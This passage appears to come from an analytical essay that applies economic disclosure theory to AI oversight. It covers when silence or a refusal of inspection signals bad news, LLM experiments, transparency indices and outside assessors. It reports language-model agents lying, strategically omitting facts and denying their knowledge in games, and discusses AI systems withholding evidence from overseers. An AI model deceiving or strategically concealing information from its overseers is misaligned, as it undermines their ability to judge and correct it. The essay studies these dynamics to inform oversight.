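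Of the restaurants that refused, 49% would have earned an A. The disclosure rates imply that about 61% of all inspections would have resulted in an A, so a refusal was only a slightly bad sign. A diner who assumed the worst about every restaurant that refused would usually have been wrong.

Grades were free, but an owner might have been away when the inspector arrived, or might not have wanted to bother deciding. If obstacles like these vary between restaurants, they could explain why restaurants with better grades disclosed more often, but not why the cleanest A restaurants were about seven percentage points less likely to disclose than other A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, because A restaurants with better online reviews and better past inspections were also less likely to disclose.

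The data record what restaurants did but not what diners inferred, so they can't settle whether diners were credulous. Refusing to disclose a grade also hid less than it would in the theory, because the county published every restaurant's violations anyway and a determined diner could work out the grade from them.

### How language models treat omissions

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play both sender and receiver in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each role against all five in 90 games with 12 facts and 90 with 24.

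The sender knew all the facts and wrote a message to the receiver. It could state each fact truthfully, misstate it or leave it out. Half of the facts were checkable. The receiver could pay for checks, with a limit of two to four in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones. It then had to estimate every fact, including those the sender had omitted. The sender paid a small fee for each claim and a penalty if a definitive check exposed a lie.

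The models behaved very differently as senders. In the smaller games, Grok and Kimi left out less than a tenth of the information, weighted by its importance to the sender, but often lied. Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini each left out about half, and Gemini also lied, while what GPT-4.1-mini said was true. In the larger games, all five models left out at least half.

Mahmud and colleagues measured how receivers treated omissions by comparing the receiver's estimate of each omitted fact with the average it would have expected before reading the message. They call the difference *pessimism*. In the larger games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini had pessimism scores between −0.02 and 0, so their estimates were almost exactly those of a credulous receiver, one that treats omissions as meaningless.

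In the smaller games, all five models were somewhat pessimistic, with scores from 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.10 for Grok. Each score is a total over the omitted facts, weighted by importance. Senders left out only about 28% of the information in those games, so a total of 0.10 could mean a substantial markdown on each omitted fact. Mahmud and colleagues also report that Gemini omitted a lot, which made receivers more pessimistic and hurt its results as a sender.

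It's unclear how pessimistic the receivers should have been. Each claim reduced the sender's payoff, so a sender might have left out a fact because it wasn't worth mentioning. The sender wanted the receiver to overestimate only some facts. It wanted accurate estimates of the rest, so it had no reason to hide bad news about them. The correct estimate of an omitted fact was probably somewhere between the average and the worst case. Mahmud and colleagues couldn't compute the best possible play, so they compared each receiver with the best one in the tournament.

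Another experiment tested only one pair of models, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. In one version, the sender could make any claim without penalty and the receiver could check nothing. In the other, the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact the sender mentioned. The sender lied much more in the first version. In the second, it mostly left out unfavorable facts instead of lying.

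However, the receiver was more pessimistic about omissions when it could check nothing than when it could check everything. The theory implies the opposite, because an omission is most suspicious when the sender could have proved the fact. The receiver seems to have become more suspicious in general because the sender was less reliable, without accounting for what each omission implied.

Models that did well as senders tended to do badly as receivers. Kimi was one of the two strongest senders but the second-weakest receiver, and Gemini was among the strongest receivers but a weak sender. People in the secret-number experiment also hid information more skillfully than they interpreted its absence. GPT-4.1-mini was by far the worst receiver, mainly because it spent too much on checks. Its estimates were almost as accurate as the others'.

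### When language models doubt honest warnings

An overseer can also be too suspicious of what it hears. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four AI agents in a game world with four rooms. Three rooms held food and the fourth was a "death room". An agent scored 2 points for being alone in a food room, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, nothing for sharing it with more, and −1 for entering the death room. One agent was told which room was the death room. The agents had 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 in which they could also commit to a room.

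The eight models were three Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.2. In the basic version, the other three agents didn't know that anyone had inside information, so they could infer nothing from silence, like an overseer who thinks no system has any evidence to show.

The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of the 392 runs, under a broad definition that includes saying nothing while others walked into danger. In the 79 runs where it was honest, about half of the uninformed agents openly doubted the warning. Among those running on Claude Opus 5, 84% did. Of the doubters, 44% then entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. In 81% of the runs where the informed agent explicitly named the death room, at least one agent still entered it.

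The doubters were wrong in these runs, but doubt isn't necessarily a bad policy. The warnings were cheap talk from a competitor, which could gain by calling a food room dangerous if it wanted the room to itself. Casey and colleagues analyzed doubt only in the runs where the informed agent was honest. In many of the others, the informed agent proposed the death room to another agent, and more suspicion might have saved lives. We would need to know how doubters did across all the runs to judge whether the agents were too suspicious.

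In a second version of the game, all four agents were told that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which one. Deception fell sharply for six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90% of its runs to none, and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%, but Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived often. The agents also believed honest warnings much more. At least one agent entered the death room in 88% of the honest runs in the basic version, but in only one of the 229 honest runs in the second.

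That is a very large effect for one added piece of information. It fits the theory's assumption that the receiver must know the sender has evidence, although here the evidence was a claim nobody could check. According to Casey and colleagues, the uninformed agents seemed to press the others more often about whether they were the informed one. An informed agent under that pressure could reveal the death room or deny knowing which it was.

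The informed agent made false statements about a room's safety or its own knowledge in 42 runs of this version, compared with one run of the basic version. In 39 of the 42, it denied having inside information. Seidmann and Stein expected guilty suspects to do something similar if juries held silence against them. If an overseer presses silent systems for answers, most of them may reveal more of the truth, but the rest may lie more.

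The experiment can't separate the change in the receivers from the change in the senders. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, named the death room in every run of the new version where they were informed. The agents may have listened because the warnings were clearer, because they knew that somebody was informed, or both.

The form of a warning did seem to matter in a separate test, which used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and Gemma 4 31B as the three uninformed ones. Casey and colleagues made the informed model more honest in two ways, by adjusting its internal activity while it ran and by training it. Both versions usually warned the others several times. At the strongest setting, the adjusted model gave longer warnings, only 4% of the uninformed agents voiced doubt, and none entered the death room. With the trained model, which gave one-line warnings, 37% of the uninformed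 agents voiced doubt, and at least one agent entered the death room in 22% of runs.

### Whether AI receivers come closer to the theory

A good receiver needs to update its beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, and some language models come close to doing this. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, showed models evidence from historical London criminal trials, a portion at a time, and asked whether the court should convict. The larger models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, while smaller ones were less consistent. But the models eventually saw all of the evidence in each trial, so the experiment didn't test what they infer when the prosecution leaves something out.

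That ability doesn't guarantee skill at interpreting silence. Most people in the secret-number experiment had no trouble using a number the sender reported, but many misinterpreted a blank message. To interpret silence, a receiver has to imagine what each type of sender would have done. Neither *Verification Required* nor *Four Bridges* gives good reason to think language models do this better than people. In the first, some receivers ignored omissions, and one was more suspicious of them in the wrong conditions. In the second, agents responded strongly to learning that somebody was informed, but the results concern how they treated warnings, not how they interpreted silence.

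Neither design meets the conditions for reading silence as the worst news, because claims were costly in *Verification Required* and nobody could prove anything in *Four Bridges*. For a direct comparison, language models could play the secret-number game, where reporting is free and truthful and the receiver knows that the sender has the number. We could then compare their guesses with people's, which averaged 2.24 and 2.28 without feedback.

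Even that test could mislead, because a model was probably trained on text about the unraveling result and might recognize the game and give the textbook answer of 1. It might still overlook a missing test result in a long safety report, where nothing marks the omission. A convincing test would include omissions that the receiver has to notice without being told.

The textbook answer also isn't always the best one. In the fixed-role groups, a receiver who always guessed 1 after silence would have been exactly right about half the time but too low by 0.73 on average, while the actual receivers' guesses were too high by 0.51. The best guess depends on what senders do. When they expect some receivers to be credulous, a few senders with middling types also stay silent. In the inspection example, if half of the overseers are credulous, a careful overseer should grant a silent system 0.17 rather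 than zero.

AI receivers could also be more alike than human receivers. Some people are credulous and others are not, so a sender who stays silent gets a mixed response. If many overseers relied on the same model, they would probably all interpret silence similarly, and the credulous share in the formula would be close to either zero or one. A developer with access to that model could test how it responds to missing information before deciding what to leave out.

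## Whether one system's openness makes another's refusal damning

When an AI system refuses inspection, an overseer can often compare it with another system that agreed. How strongly the refusal suggests that the first system has something to hide depends on a *likelihood ratio* like the one Milgrom used to rank news. Here, the ratio is how many times likelier an untrustworthy system is to refuse than a trustworthy one.

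Suppose that 10% of systems are untrustworthy and that 95% of those refuse inspection.

| Share of trustworthy systems that refuse | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a system that refuses is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 26% |
| 5% | 19 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 91% |

The untrustworthy systems behave the same way in every row. The overseer's conclusion depends on how many trustworthy systems also refuse, and another system's openness might help the overseer estimate that number.

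### When a peer's openness adds nothing

If all the conditions for unraveling hold, the overseer in the inspection example values a silent system at 0, even if the overseer has never dealt with any other system. A second system's agreement to be inspected can't lower that value. Openness can make a peer's refusal look worse only if some friction, such as an inspection cost or doubt about whether the silent system could disclose, had kept its value above 0.

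Even then, the overseer may learn nothing new when a system accepts inspection. When inspection costs 0.1, four in five systems accept it, and the overseer values those that refuse at 0.1. An overseer that knows the cost already expects most systems to accept, so it has no reason to revise its valuation of the refusers when they do.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove a related result for two senders who may each have evidence about the same question. If disclosure is free, each sender hides exactly what it would hide alone, because it does best by making its own contribution to the receiver's opinion as favorable as possible, whatever the other sender reveals. The receiver learns more from two senders than from one, but one sender's openness doesn't make the other disclose more.

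### Showing that disclosure is possible

A peer's acceptance matters more when the overseer doubts that systems can disclose. If that acceptance lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance that a system has no means of proof from 0.81 to 0.25, the value of silence falls from 0.47 to 0.33.

One acceptance could plausibly cause a revision of that size. Suppose the overseer thinks a new inspection method is equally likely to work on 10% of systems or on 90% of them. A silent system then has an even chance of being unable to disclose, and the value of silence is 0.41. If another system accepts inspection and the method works, the odds become nine to one that it works on 90% of systems, and the value of silence falls to 0.30. A second acceptance lowers it only to 0.25, and further acceptances cannot take it below 0.24. If the first system the overseer asks declines instead, the value of the next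 system's silence rises to 0.44, because the method is now slightly more likely to be one that rarely works.

Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, studied this kind of effect among companies. After Citibank announced how much of its Third World lending was in default, other banks made similar announcements. After the waste-disposal company Chambers Development took a write-off, others in the industry did too. Dye and Sridharan also mention insurers that disclosed, one after another, what they might owe for hurricanes and earthquakes. The first announcement suggests that the other companies have probably worked out their own figures, so investors become less willing to believe that a silent company has nothing to report.

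According to Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman's *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), outside news matters in Dye and Sridharan's model because of what it implies about whether a silent firm has information. The content of the news has no bearing on the firm's value. Similarly, a good or bad result from inspecting one AI system would show equally well that the inspection works. But that system has to resemble the uninspected one in the relevant respect. A successful inspection of a small model may be poor evidence that anyone could inspect a model a thousand times larger.

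One system's openness may also help overseers notice that another's results are missing. In the earlier example, where disclosure is free and always possible, if seeing one system's results next to a blank entry reduced the share of credulous overseers from 50% to 10%, the share of systems that stay silent would fall from 33% to 9%.

### Changing what disclosure or silence costs

The first inspection may be the most expensive, because inspectors have to build their tools and negotiate confidentiality terms. If it reduces the cost for later systems from 0.2 to 0.1, the value of silence also falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and systems between 0.2 and 0.4 now accept inspection. Costs could also rise if inspectors have a long queue after the first system opens, or if the published findings help attackers find weaknesses in similar systems. A later refusal would then be easier to excuse.

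One system's openness can lead to penalties for others that stay silent, for instance from regulators. Kartik and colleagues call such a penalty a *concealment cost*. They mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries.

Two senders' disclosures can reinforce or replace each other, depending on which kind of cost is larger. The reason is a theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021), which shows that when two people disagree, each expects new evidence, on average, to bring the other's opinion closer to their own.

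Suppose two developers use the same training method, and each has some evidence about whether it is safe. Based on its evidence, the first developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the method is safe, but the overseer would estimate 40% if that developer stayed silent. Disclosure therefore raises the overseer's estimate by 20 percentage points. Now suppose the second developer will publish a test of the method that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The first developer expects the test to correct some of the overseer's pessimism, raising the estimate to 47% on average even if it stays silent. Its own disclosure would then add only 13 points. If the drawbacks of disclosing are as large as the benefit of a 15-point gain, the first developer discloses when it is alone and stays silent when the second developer publishes.

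A penalty for concealment reverses this. Suppose the first developer's evidence puts the chance at only 30%, but the overseer would still estimate 40% if the developer stayed silent. Silence would gain the developer 10 points, more than a penalty worth 8. But the developer expects the other developer's test to correct some of the overseer's optimism, lowering the estimate to 36.5% on average. Silence then gains it only 6.5 points, so it discloses.

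Kartik and colleagues prove that disclosures are substitutes under a disclosure cost and complements under a concealment cost. The substitution differs from ordinary free-riding because it occurs even when one sender wants to raise the receiver's estimate and the other wants to lower it. When disclosure is costly, a receiver can be worse off with two senders than with one, and can also be worse off when the disclosure cost falls for both senders. When concealment is costly, adding a sender always helps the receiver. The proofs require the senders' evidence to be independent conditional on the truth, which might not hold for two developers who used the same benchmark.

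In this model, a peer's openness makes a refusal less suspicious when disclosure costs dominate, because more senders with fairly good evidence then stay silent. An overseer that wants one developer's openness to put pressure on others would do better to penalize silence than to hope the others follow.

### News about systems of the same lineage

AI systems can resemble each other far more closely than companies do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that developers can easily duplicate software and so spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. It lists correlated failures among the resulting risks. If the overseer knows that a silent system is an exact copy of an inspected one, it already knows the silent system's x, and the refusal is irrelevant. Two systems built from the same base model but trained differently are a harder case.

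The model by Libgober and colleagues can represent this. In it, a manager may have evidence of a firm's value, and investors also receive outside news that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which. We can replace the news with an inspection result for a related system. Suppose there is a 75% chance that two sibling systems have the same x and a 25% chance that their values of x are unrelated. Suppose also that one system in ten can't disclose, and that the second sibling has to accept or refuse inspection before anyone knows the first one's result.

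With these numbers, the second sibling discloses if its x is above 0.32, compared with 0.24 if it had no sibling. If its x is between 0.24 and 0.32, it now stays silent and relies on the first sibling's result.

| First sibling's result | Value of the second if nobody has asked it | Value of the second if it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
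| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Silence lowers the overseer's estimate of the second system's value by 0.08 if its sibling scored 0.1, but by 0.27 if its sibling scored 0.9. A system that also scored 0.9 would have disclosed its score if it could, so silence suggests that the sibling's score doesn't apply to the second system. The overseer therefore lowers the probability that the two are alike from 75% to 44%. If the sibling scored 0.1, the overseer would expect a similar system to stay silent, so the probability rises to 89%.

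So a good result for one system does make its sibling's refusal more damaging, although the sibling still benefits overall from the association, except near the threshold. When the first system's result improves from 0.31 to 0.33, the silent sibling's value falls from 0.30 to 0.28, because a system at 0.33 would have disclosed and a system at 0.31 would not. Libgober and colleagues' central finding is that better outside news can lower a silent firm's value in this way.

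If the second sibling can wait for the result, that reversal disappears. After a score of 0.9, silence is worth 0.51, so systems between 0.24 and 0.51 that would otherwise have disclosed can stay silent and benefit from their sibling's score. After a score of 0.1, silence is worth only 0.11, and almost every system that can disclose does so.

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, found the same asymmetry in a model of companies that choose when to release information. Bad market news triggers immediate disclosures and good news slows them, so bad announcements arrive in clusters. The result holds only if companies could have disclosed before the market news. According to Acharya's summary of the paper, they often wait because they can't take a disclosure back, and disclosing early gives up the chance that public news will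 raise their value even more. Just before the news, there may be a period when no company volunteers anything. If developers know that an inspection result for a similar system is due next week, their silence this week is weaker evidence than usual.

### When the best systems can rely on outside evidence

Outside evidence can also lead the most trustworthy systems to stop disclosing. In *Inside and outside information*, Quigley and Walther (2017) study banks in a financial crisis. Each bank can pay to prove what its assets are worth, and a regulator then publishes a somewhat inaccurate stress test. Investors withdraw their money unless they expect the bank's assets to be worth more than some minimum.

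Without the stress test, every bank above the minimum discloses, and investors abandon the silent ones. But if the test is accurate enough, the best banks can stay silent, rely on an impressive result, and save the cost of disclosure. Silent banks are then better on average, so investors accept a less impressive test result from them. This makes silence attractive to slightly weaker banks, which improves the silent group again. Quigley and Walther call this process *reverse unraveling*.

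The same could happen if related systems' results gave an overseer a rough score for each AI system. Suppose the overseer grants access to systems it expects to be at 0.6 or above, and inspection costs a tenth of what access is worth. Without scores, all systems above 0.6 accept inspection, and silent systems average 0.3. Now suppose each system will get a score within 0.1 of its x, but must decide whether to accept inspection before seeing it. At first, only systems above 0.78 are confident enough to skip inspection. Their silence raises the overseer's estimate of silent systems, which leads the rest of the systems above 0.71 to skip it too. Only systems between 0.6 and 0.71 still accept. About a third of silent systems are now above 0.71, and the overseer should value a silent system at 0.48 before looking at its score.

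Quigley and Walther emphasize that a small change in accuracy can have a large effect. In this example, if scores can be off by as much as 0.23, there is an equilibrium in which every system above 0.6 accepts inspection. If the maximum error is 0.22, that equilibrium disappears. The top 0.4% of systems would stay silent, and the feedback would continue until the top 16% were silent.

The result depends on systems choosing before they see their scores. If a good system could respond to an unlucky score by accepting inspection, it would, and a system's silence after a poor score would again count against it. Quigley and Walther justify the assumption for banks by arguing that investors may flee before a bank can prepare its evidence, but an AI overseer could usually wait for the evidence.

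### Comparison among rivals

Suppose an overseer must choose between two systems for a job and will pick the one it expects to be more trustworthy. System A has accepted inspection and system B has not. A's result then sets the bar B must clear, like the bar in the earlier access decision.

If A's result is 0.7, B loses when it is silent, because even an average system would be at only 0.5. B has to disclose to win, and will do so if its x is above 0.7. The overseer can infer from B's silence that B is below 0.7, with an average of 0.35, but has no reason to assume B is at 0. A system at 0.65 has nothing to gain from proving that it would come second. If A's result is only 0.2, B can win without disclosing, so its silence may be uninformative. A rival's openness therefore puts pressure on B only when the rival's result is strong.

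Suijs's model of two firms competing for an investor's money shows this more starkly. Each firm's return is either above or below a midpoint that only the investor knows. If one firm discloses a return below the midpoint, the silent firm can't be worse and may be better, so the investor gives the silent firm all the money. If the disclosed return is above the midpoint, the silent firm can't be better and gets nothing. Full disclosure therefore depends on the investor committing to assume the worst, because after seeing a rival's poor result, the investor would rather give the silent firm the benefit of the doubt.

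### What companies do when their peers disclose

*When You Talk, I Remain Silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2022) studied private companies in Germany, where only some must by law publish their accounts. In 2007, the government began to enforce this rule effectively for companies whose owners have limited liability. The country's largest credit bureau then held about 68% more financial statements from those companies and about 43% fewer from companies with unlimited liability, which the rule didn't cover.

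The fall might have happened because the bureau stopped asking, so Breuer and colleagues also examined what companies published themselves. They compared small companies with medium-sized ones just above the legal size limit, which have to publish much more. To estimate how much each would have published voluntarily, they used much larger companies as a benchmark and adjusted for how many people viewed each company's filings. Medium-sized companies published around 65% more than this estimate, while small ones published 35% less. These figures imply that a 10% increase in disclosure by regulated companies leads unregulated ones to disclose about 5% less.

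The benchmark is questionable, since large companies differ from small ones in many ways. But the gap was also wider in industries where companies' assets move together more closely and in places with more medium-sized companies. Those comparisons don't depend on the benchmark. Breuer and colleagues think lenders and credit bureaus learn about silent companies from similar ones that publish. The credit bureau, for example, uses published figures to estimate the assets and sales of other companies in the same industry.

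Drug companies also seem to disclose less when their peers disclose more. Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, examined 5,035 clinical trials by US companies between 2007 and 2014. Companies were less likely to disclose a trial's results if their peers had published results for the same medical condition, and those that did disclose were less likely to do so on time. They report that the risk of helping competitors is an important factor.

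Other studies have found the opposite. *Herd Behavior in Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* (Brown 2005) found signs of herding in companies' forecasts of their capital spending. Managers might learn from other companies' decisions to disclose, or follow them to protect their own reputations. *Disclosure Spillovers Through ESG Ratings* (Keeve) studied a 2017 British rule that made companies publish their gender pay gaps. Companies outside the rule became more likely to publish theirs if their environmental and social ratings were similar to those of covered companies. The effect was larger among companies with similar ratings than among companies of similar market value, which suggests competition for ratings was responsible.

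These findings are compatible if receivers use peers' disclosures differently. A credit bureau uses them to fill gaps, so a company loses little by staying silent, much as in the model with disclosure costs. A rating agency ranks companies against each other, so a silent company may fall behind as others publish, much as in the model with concealment costs. An overseer that uses one AI system's results to estimate another's x could therefore encourage silence, while one that ranks systems by how much they disclose could discourage it.

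In the German and British cases, the law required the first group of companies to disclose. Their disclosures therefore didn't show that they had good news or low costs, as voluntary disclosures might have.

### Who opens first

Systems that volunteer for inspection aren't a random sample. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model of private disclosure costs, those that disclose tend to have good news, low disclosure costs, or both. In the earlier example, where half of all systems have no disclosure cost and half have a cost of 0.2, systems with a cost make up 71% of those that stay silent.

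A developer that already publishes its models' weights gives up few secrets by allowing an inspection, so its acceptance is poor evidence that a rival with secret weights would also give up little. Similarly, a system at 0.95 gains so much from disclosure that we can infer little from its acceptance about whether disclosure would be worthwhile for a system at 0.5.

Timing adds to this selection. Libgober and colleagues find that managers with good information disclose before outside news arrives when doing so costs less than waiting. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, the first of two senders discloses less if the second is more likely to have evidence. A first sender that discloses anyway probably has unusually strong evidence.

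When many systems are free to volunteer, the fact that one has done so may carry almost no information. In the example where 10% of systems are untrustworthy, an overseer might think it equally likely that trustworthy systems refuse 60% of the time or 5% of the time. Before seeing any other system's choice, it would put the chance that a system that refuses is untrustworthy at 25%. If ten trustworthy systems could volunteer independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 99.4% at the higher refusal rate and nearly 100% at the lower one. The overseer can't tell which rate is correct from seeing that one system volunteered, so its estimate stays at 25%.

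The overseer would learn more by choosing a system at random. If that system accepts inspection and proves trustworthy, the chance that a refusing system is untrustworthy rises to 33%. If the overseer asks ten systems at random, and nine accept and prove trustworthy while the tenth refuses, the chance that the tenth is untrustworthy is 68%.

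## What AI developers disclose and how their silence is read

AI developers are the senders whose conduct we can observe today. Researchers have put the same questions to many of them at once, whereas no overseer can yet pick AI systems at random and ask them to submit to inspection. If developers' disclosure had unraveled, nearly all of them would answer nearly every question, and only those with the worst answers would stay silent.

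### What the measurements show

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Most of these record whether a company publishes a specific fact about its main model, such as where its training data came from. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

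| Information about the main model | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, by the time of release | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| How well the safety measures work | 3 |
| What the model cost to build | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the tests | 0 |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The fall is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new that year and only nine were unchanged. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, Stanford HAI, gives the same caution about the change in criteria.

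Participation is better evidence. In 2024, 14 companies prepared their own reports for the index. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. One company that declined to take part said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to accept because the three top scorers all sell to businesses.

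In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these into 30 indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but 11 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

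A zero in that study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private. The researchers also gave credit on watermarking to companies that make no audio or images and so had nothing to watermark, which largely explains the 92% average for that commitment.

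US public companies also announce important events to investors on Form 8-K. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 such filings about AI, from 1,741 companies, between November 2022 and September 2025 for *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They had a language model classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, and it rated 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. The filings rarely mentioned safety problems.

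The summary of that paper calls about two-thirds of the filings "overwhelmingly positive", but the classification had only three categories and didn't measure how positive a filing was. We also don't know how much bad news there was to report. If two-thirds of all AI news at these companies was good, full disclosure would produce the same proportions. We can learn little about the leading developers from this sample. Amazon, the most frequent filer among the technology giants, made 14 of the filings, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was then a public company. Anthropic has since gone public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), so it now has to file.

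### How graders treat a company that doesn't answer

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, sent nine developers a survey in April 2026. Many of its 35 questions covered matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

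Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using the survey answers and public evidence. Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing area. The experts choose their own weights, but if they weighted the ten equally, answering would directly account for only a sixtieth of a company's overall grade. The indirect effect of refusing could be larger, because the graders would have less evidence in the company's favor.

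The four companies that didn't answer received the four lowest overall scores, between 0.33 and 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4.0. We would expect this pattern if the better companies disclosed and the worse ones hid. But Z.ai did answer, and it scored 0.88, almost the same as Alibaba Cloud. A weak company apparently gained little by answering, which could explain why others near the bottom didn't. The missing answers may also have contributed to the low scores.

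The graders disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" about governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it's difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Silence on one subject is also weak evidence of secrecy in general. xAI had answered the survey before but didn't in 2026, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Yet xAI publishes its chatbot's system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the chatbot, while Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI do not. Participation in the survey isn't spreading either. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of the eight companies then in the index answered the previous survey. The index now covers nine.

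Wan and colleagues handled silence differently, by writing reports for six companies that hadn't submitted any and showing all 13 companies their draft scores. The companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 items each, and the average score rose by about ten points. If the researchers had taken the first round of silence at face value, they would have been wrong about roughly one item in ten.

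Some apparent silence was only a failure to find what a company had said. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 items per company, and the people found information that the agent had missed on eight. An overseer should search thoroughly, and preferably ask the company, before inferring anything from a gap.

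### Outside assessors in late 2026

Three announcements within two months could show one developer's openness putting pressure on others. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

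Government pressure explains the last of these better than peer pressure does. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 16 days before Anthropic's announcement. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI may each have been preparing for the same demand, in which case they would have acted at about the same time even if they had ignored each other.

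Anthropic may not have gone first, either, and may have been catching up with OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, as it stood on July 21, so OpenAI had probably given METR access well before Anthropic's announcement. In July, the Future of Life Institute's graders praised OpenAI's external testing and faulted Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

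A peer effect could still have influenced the timing or terms of OpenAI's agreements. The case for one would be stronger if a developer outside the six, such as Mistral or DeepSeek, gave assessors access without pressure from its government.

The agreements leave both companies some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If an OpenAI assessor reports no problem, there may be none, or the problem may fall outside the agreed scope, have been redacted, or appear in a later report.

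Even so, these reports are better evidence than results the companies select themselves. Each company accepted the terms before it knew what the assessors would find, so it is partly like a sender who has committed in advance. Hiring an auditor has the same effect only if the auditor can report to someone other than the company. But the deadline makes one kind of silence easier to interpret, because if one of the six companies has named no auditor by January, people can reasonably ask whether it has broken its promise.

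### Why developers stay silent

The most convincing explanation for developers' silence about training data and computing power is that disclosure could cost them money. On average, companies disclosed 15% of the information Wan and colleagues looked for about the properties of their training data and 26% of the information about computing power. Copyright owners are suing several developers, and a developer that lists its sources may help their case. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Large developers may also see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Publishing risk test results could also expose a company to lawsuits from people its model harms, whereas publishing capability results helps it sell the model.

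These costs affect what silence is evidence of. A developer that hides its data sources may well have used copyrighted books, but its silence is little evidence of whether its model is dangerous.

IBM's score of 95 shows that some companies can fully disclose information about their data and computing. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more on its methods has more to protect. IBM is therefore a poor guide to what leading developers such as OpenAI or Google would lose by disclosing as much.

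A second possible explanation is that companies don't have the information. IBM and Writer, for instance, say they lack data about how people use their models, because other businesses run the products. Wan and colleagues give credit for such an answer if the company names whoever does have the information, which makes the excuse easier to check. In other cases the evidence may not exist. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company never ran a test or chose not to publish it.

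Ignorance can't explain the largest gaps in disclosure, however. A developer surely knows roughly how much data and computing power it used and what the model cost. These are among the facts that companies disclose least often, so most of the silence about them must be deliberate.

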